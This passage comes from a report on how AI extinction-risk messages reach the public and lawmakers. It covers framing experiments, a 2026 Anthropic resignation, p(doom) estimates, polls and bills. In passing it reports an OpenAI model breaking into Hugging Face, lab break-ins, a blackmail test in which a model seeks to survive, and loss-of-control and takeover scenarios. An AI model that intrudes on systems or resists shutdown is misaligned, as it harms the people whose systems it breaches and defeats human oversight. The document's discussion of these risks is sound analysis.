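2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge in investment, and thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. One of them has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI.

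In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a simpler version of the argument, that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

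The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

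Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction argument. It fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, which they needed to do because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. It also did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The results of that experiment imply that the true effect on the impact rating lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least right after readers have seen a few headlines.

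Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

This leaves open what happens in legislatures and newsrooms. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with limited hearing time or an editor with limited space has to choose between subjects. None of the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues list is about how worried ordinary readers feel. Some legislators take the possibility of distraction seriously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords has said that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated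 and must not distract policymakers. A researcher could count hearings, bills and news stories about discrimination or deepfakes before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. The results would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had brought more attention to every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Warnings about extinction may fail to persuade people even if they don't harm other causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk to the public about nearby harms instead. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages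 about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. The researchers did not include a group that saw no message, so the scores can't show whether the extinction messages persuaded anyone. Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and without it people picked that theme's messages as best about as often as worst. Existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the weakest "across all demographics".

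People may also say that a message would make them act and then not act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants to mobilise the public about AI, and the others work at a campaign agency and a think tank. They believe the extinction argument, so they had no obvious reason to want it to do badly. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to use public anger about nearby harms to win rules on testing, audits and liability, and hope that the same rules help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots.

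Part of their explanation is that people engage more with risks that feel close to their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on two subjects other than AI risk. Some participants wrote a story, with help from a language model, about their own lives in which cuts to science funding had delayed a medical appointment or a cyberattack on satellites had disrupted their day. Others read a story by an expert or used the same system to write about something unrelated.

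Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of answers) in the science funding experiment (1,007 people) and 0.38 in the satellite experiment (894 people). These effects are modest but clear. Support for policies to address the risk rose by 0.54 in the satellite experiment, but by only 0.16 in the science funding experiment. Compared with unrelated writing, the rise in the science funding experiment was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Making a risk feel closer evidently doesn't always change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues also replaced two attitude questions with seven in the satellite experiment, which may account for some of the difference.

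### A real incident and other tests from 2026

In July and August 2026 the focus-group firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. The first script, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and Engagious says the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect".

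The result is suggestive at best, because the firm gives no numbers and changed other parts of the script between rounds. It also changed the messenger and the evidence together, so the comparison can't show whether conservatives distrusted the executives or wanted a real case. A better test would use four scripts, with executives and independent scientists each giving the warning with and without the incident. If the incident helped both messengers, conservatives had wanted different evidence. If the scientists did better than the executives without the incident, distrust of the executives was part of the problem.

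Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, including incident reporting and a way to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone campaigning for those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

Critics of safety research also object to describing AI in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without such language. For example, one version said that nobody understands how models "think", while the other referred to the "mechanisms behind them". The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who read a separate packet of warnings about catastrophe. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to most views. But the articles were neutral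 explainers, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a model in a blackmail test is described as "wanting" to survive.

People who read the warnings thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. The change in views on society is more reliable than the change on safety testing, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after. They asked different questions about safety testing each time, and they compared people who read the warnings only with their own earlier answers. Confidence would therefore appear to fall if the later questions simply drew more doubtful answers.

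*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has a similar weakness, because it had no comparison group and the speaker was one of its two authors. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six percentage points after the discussion at Harvard. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject, but fell by four among the ten who called themselves experts. This pattern fits the idea that people unfamiliar with the subject are easier to persuade. None of these 2026 tests involved legislators or their staff.

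### Does defining a term help?

AI safety researchers often hear that they should avoid jargon or at least define it. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill et al., 2019) tested both pieces of advice on 650 American adults. Participants read three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D printing of living tissue. Half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and half read the same information in plain words. Some participants could see definitions by holding the mouse over a term.

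On a seven-point scale of how easy the text was to read, the plain version scored 5.27 and the technical version 4.57. Offering definitions made no significant difference. People who found the text harder also tended to resist the message more, see the technology as riskier and support it less. Through this chain, jargon had only a small effect, raising perceived risk by about a tenth of a point and lowering support by slightly less. Bullock and colleagues call the effects large based on how well the whole statistical model predicts people's answers, which doesn't measure how much the jargon changed those answers.

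A second paper on the same participants, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, found that jargon also reduced their interest in science and how well they felt they understood it. Hillary Shulman, its lead author, said in Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) that difficult words tell people "that they don't belong".

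These results apply only partly to AI terms. Ten technical terms in three sentences is a lot, and a two-page briefing that explains "instrumental convergence" once may not have the same effect. The definitions were also hidden until a reader looked for them, so they may have failed because few people did. "Alignment" causes a different problem because it is an ordinary word with a special meaning. A reader can misunderstand the claim without finding it difficult, and a definition should help there. Legislators' staff may also mind technical language less than the general public does, because they read so much of it. Sending committee staff two versions of the same briefing and asking them to explain the argument back would test this.

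Jargon can even make a weak argument look better. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) found that technical terms could make explanations more satisfying even while making them harder to understand. People assumed the jargon filled a gap in the explanation. The effect shrank when they tried to write their own explanation. A listener might likewise accept "instrumental convergence" as proof that an AI system would resist shutdown, when the term only names the claim.

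| Study | Who was tested | Outcome | Which framing did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | Clicks, webinar sign-up and attendance | Stories and expert information about equal, as were competition and ethics |
| Jacobson and colleagues (not an experiment) | 129 state legislators, plus case studies | Opinions and votes | Transparency won support from both parties, while racial bias tended to divide them |
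| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK | Ratings of AI's risks | Extinction headlines raised concern about extinction without consistently lowering concern about present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Choice of most and least compelling message | Jobs, then children, with extinction last |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues (not about AI risk) | 1,901 adults | Closeness of the risk and policy support | Personal stories felt closer, but clearly raised policy support only for satellites |
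| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Dial reactions and discussion | A real incident beat executives' warnings, mainly among conservatives |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 Americans | Change in views of AI | Human-like and plain descriptions about equal |
| Bullock and colleagues | 650 American adults | Ease of reading, resistance, perceived risk and support | Plain words, even against jargon with definitions |

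## September 2026: a 10% chance of extinction reaches the public

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which warnings about AI would make them act, and warnings about extinction came last. Eleven months later, a resignation notice that mentioned AI killing everyone drew more than 100 million views on the social network X within days. In reply, a colleague put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. AI safety researchers had exchanged such estimates for years, but the practice was new to many of the people who saw this one.

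### The resignation and the reply

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hajdari (2026) reports in *'A gamble with our lives'* that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt trapped, because they believed less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down. He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives toned this down for the press.

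Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, another team leader there, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

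Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low, according to a Sky News report carried by Gaydio. He was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. A reader who combined the two posts would conclude that there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which implies more than twice the yearly risk of a 10% chance by 2036.

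### What kind of number is it?

Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), a degree of belief rather than a measurement, and events will barely test it. If humanity survives to 2036, that will favour a sceptic who said 0% over Hubinger by only 10 to 9, because Hubinger gave survival a 90% chance.

A researcher might reach 10% by multiplying several guesses. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that someone believes there is:

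- a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years
- a 40% chance that, if so, people lose control of it
- a 50% chance that, if they do, everyone dies

Multiplied together, these make 10%. The person who holds these beliefs is mostly unsure how the world works, and could learn more. They don't think of extinction as a random event that humanity risks afresh every year. The total would fall to zero if experiments showed that people would certainly keep control, and rise to 25% if experiments showed that people would certainly lose it.

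An overseer who sees the steps behind a risk estimate can say which one they doubt. But Hubinger's post gave only the overall probability, and GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out.

Other well-known estimates are hard to compare with his because they describe different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several, and Bove (2023) reported Paul Christiano's estimate in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*.

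| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takes over and many or most people die |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |

Amodei's 25% could include a great many disasters that leave most people alive, so he may be no gloomier than Hubinger.

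### A hundred times the tolerable limit

Some regulators already set limits on the risk of death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, including risks to people who live near a chemical plant. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an activity may impose on a member of the public for society's benefit. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year.

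If the yearly risk *r* stays the same for ten years, Hubinger's figure implies (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%, or roughly 100 times the limit for the public. Constant risk is a crude assumption, since Hubinger thinks that present models pose little risk and that most of the danger comes later.

Researchers argue about whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 20%, but both figures are well above HSE's limit, which is equivalent to about 0.1% over a decade or 1% over a century. Many people who consider themselves sceptics would put the chance at 1%.

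HSE also regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of hazardous plants, extended this rule by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, that gives a limit of one in 800 billion a year. This figure is not a usable limit, because HSE meant the rule for major industrial sites and called its limits guidelines, but it does show how badly a 10% chance of extinction fits the usual methods of regulating risk.

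An engineer who estimates the risk from a chemical plant can draw on records of how often valves and alarms fail, but Hubinger had no comparable records. Axios explained that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, with no known way to make it safe.

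Uncertainty doesn't reassure a regulator, though a researcher may feel that the Boeing comparison misses the point because the number only meant "we really don't know". HSE expects the best available scientific evidence and, where evidence is lacking, the best available scientific advice. If a plant's own safety chief said that the risk was over 10%, that the figure was a guess and that there was no plan, an inspector would not dismiss the warning because the figure was a guess. So a regulator who takes Hubinger's figure as a warning has understood him well enough, but would be wrong to think that someone had measured the 10% or that it rules out 3% or 30%.

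Researchers and regulators also compare the risk with different alternatives. An Anthropic employee might think that the chance of extinction is 10% if the company continues and 12% if it leaves the race to others. On those invented figures, going to work lowers the risk. A government can restrain every company in its territory at once, so it has less reason to accept the race as a fact of nature. (It still has to worry about companies elsewhere.)

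### Unlikely, very unlikely and rain

Describing the risk in words might not have been clearer than giving a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives fixed meanings to phrases in its reports. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from the reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Readers gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers also varied with their views on climate change. A later study found the same tendency towards 50% in 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase helped readers interpret it as intended.

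On the climate panel's scale, an estimate of 15% counts as "unlikely". With a 15% estimate, Hubinger could truthfully have written that AI is unlikely to kill everyone in the next decade, but almost nobody would have shared it. A reader who saw only that sentence might also have been reassured, which is a good argument for giving the number.

People can still misunderstand a percentage if they don't know what it is a percentage of. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities in 2005 what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer, while many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. People make this mistake despite seeing weather forecasts all their lives, and Hubinger's number has no set of similar decades to refer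 to.

### Was it marketing?

Many people assumed that the warnings were advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Others suspected the big companies of wanting rules that only they could afford to follow. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing". But she also said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values.

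The theory fits Coxon badly. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still has a stake in OpenAI, but calling OpenAI reckless is unlikely to raise its value. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and so had more to gain, yet he had told future shareholders that the company lacked a plan for its most serious problem.

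Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* makes the best case that the belief is sincere. People in this field have stated it since the 2000s, long before anyone had a product to sell. Goedecke finds the apocalypse "too silly to credit", so he has no obvious wish to defend the belief.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, believes Coxon acted in good faith, but says people at the leading labs work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. Marks's comments about senior staff don't settle whether Lambert is right. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, or because the most worried people joined first and rose furthest.

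Lambert rejects the argument on its merits. He considers complete extinction so improbable that it isn't worth discussing, though he takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. Coxon and Hubinger expect AI to speed up its own improvement until nobody can follow it, but Lambert expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to slow the process.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treats the posts as something like a confession by people who think they are building a weapon of mass destruction and don't intend to stop. He wants companies to stop building agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and without the usual safeguards. This demand is much more specific than anything in Hubinger's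 post, even though Newport rejects Hubinger's premise. Stopping would have a drawback, because companies use such agents partly to find out what their models can do.

Outsiders also had trouble checking anything for themselves. That week the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Anthropic declined to comment, and the Cabinet Office would not say whether the report was true.

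### "Receipts"

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no proof and nothing for the public or regulators to act on. Coxon named no dangerous project, published no emails and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy.

The complaint about remedies is only partly right. According to Hajdari, Coxon thought the summer's incidents had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to slow down, and that the world might eventually need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But he did not say who would enforce a ban or how anyone would detect a breach, so a senator's aide would have found little to use in drafting legislation. His most direct appeal was to other researchers.

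Coxon may not have had any proof to give. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. Axios called him a whistleblower, but whistleblowers normally reveal wrongdoing, and laws that protect them or require incident reports don't help much with a prediction. He could have set out the chain of events he expected and what would change his mind, much as an engineer who expects a bridge to fail can show the calculation. That would have given sceptics something to examine without his leaking any internal documents.

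Forlini still thought his post might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, perhaps because it set no high standard of proof.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones?

More senior people had issued similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares their reach.

| Who | When | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, leaving Google | May 2023 | None given (he spoke to the New York Times) |
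| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the figure counts views, and one person can account for several.

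One possible explanation is that Hubinger, a current colleague, publicly confirmed the story. Leike and Sharma had no current colleague back them publicly. But Hubinger's post had about 10 million views when Coxon's had over 100 million, so most of those views did not come through his. News coverage of Hubinger's number may still have sent people to Coxon's thread.

Recent incidents may have mattered more. Hinton, Leike and Sharma all spoke before the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The Engagious focus groups had responded better to the Hugging Face break-in than to executives' warnings.

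Lichtenberg emphasises anger about data centres. Several pollsters found that public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst about them. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post were the same ones who objected to data centres.

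The incidents and the data centres cannot fully explain the public response. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for the rapid rise of machine intelligence. Both warnings reached people who had heard about the break-ins and disliked data centres, but neither caught on in the same way.

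The wording may help explain that. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, which readers can understand without background knowledge. Lambert adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.

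It may also have been mostly luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it and still more hear it. A related idea is the information cascade, in which people see that many others believe something and reasonably copy them instead of relying on their own judgement.

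A small difference in how contagious a post is can have a huge effect on its reach. Suppose a post starts with 100,000 views and each view leads, through sharing, to another 0.9 views on average. The total will be 100,000 / (1 − 0.9), or one million, which is about what Sharma got. If each view leads to 0.999 more, the total is 100 million. The second post is only 11% more contagious but gets a hundred times as many views. So the reach of Coxon's post doesn't require a cause a hundred times as strong, and it is no evidence that Coxon was more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

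All of these explanations could be true at once, and a single case isn't enough to tell them apart. X could narrow the possibilities by publishing when sharing began to rise sharply and whether it sped up after Hubinger replied.

### Did the public change its mind?

Many Americans had told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity well before September. The questions varied a good deal.

| Poll | Date | Result |
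|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | 53% of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI |
| Politico | Reported 16 September 2026 | 63% feared that AI could end humanity |
| Quinnipiac University | Reported 30 September 2026 | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

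The first result comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the second from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the third from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributes what seems to be the same poll to Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", which is milder than the terror in Landymore's title.

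The table does not show a rise from 27% to 73% in four months, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as most people who buy fire insurance are. The first two polls, both taken before the resignation, differ by 26 points, which suggests how much the wording and the choice of respondents affect the results.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question from March in the same words, so the two results can be compared. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The question isn't about extinction, so the result can't rule out that the episode affected people's fear of extinction, but it evidently didn't transform their general view of AI.

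YouGov has also repeated a question about AI ending the human race. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In YouGov's latest survey, the figures were 61% and 44%. Extinction may be turning into a partisan issue, as algorithmic discrimination did.

How much voters fear AI may matter less than how high they rank it among other issues. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought it likely to cause extinction but did not rank it that high. That quarter may not have believed this in the way they believe that rents are rising, or they may have seen nothing they could do about it.

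Quinnipiac also found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves, which was the main danger Coxon and Hubinger had warned about.

### Washington and Westminster

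Politicians reacted within two days, but some apparent reactions had begun earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The bill would also pause other advanced development until a new regulator set safety rules, and it includes prison sentences of up to 20 years. A poll reported by Common Dreams the day after the resignation found support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, but the pollster had probably asked the questions before the public had heard of Coxon. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced his own bill against superintelligence on the day Coxon resigned, so Coxon can't have inspired it.

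In direct response, former minister Darren Jones wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 9 September, citing Hubinger and asking for a multinational treaty on AI.

Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked the government's "woke AI 'safety' standards" two years earlier, called the risk "scary as hell". He said he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on a bill about catastrophic risks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators were still drafting the bill, had not released the text and might introduce it the following week, though some news reports treated it as if it already existed.

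LaCasse (2026) wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Gold did not go that far, and reported that companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. Senators rarely write and circulate a draft in two days, so the resignation more likely sped up work they had already started.

Cruz described the bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That is the misuse argument, whereas Coxon and Hubinger had warned about superintelligence that nobody could control. In 2023 Richard Blumenthal mistook a warning about extinction for one about jobs. Cruz may have made a similar mistake, or he may have chosen the part of the problem he could get votes for, but his statement is too short to show which.

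Congress already had proposals that dealt with loss of control. The 22 July version of the FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), listed "loss of control" of a model among the critical safety incidents it covered. Rep. Lieu's office announced a bipartisan "kill switch" bill the same month, after the break-ins.

President Donald Trump at first dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, calling them a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form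 of robust regulation". These remarks do not explain why he went from denying the danger to saying it needed managing.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, described three major federal proposals, not including the one from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Coxon had asked for. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by 4 December.
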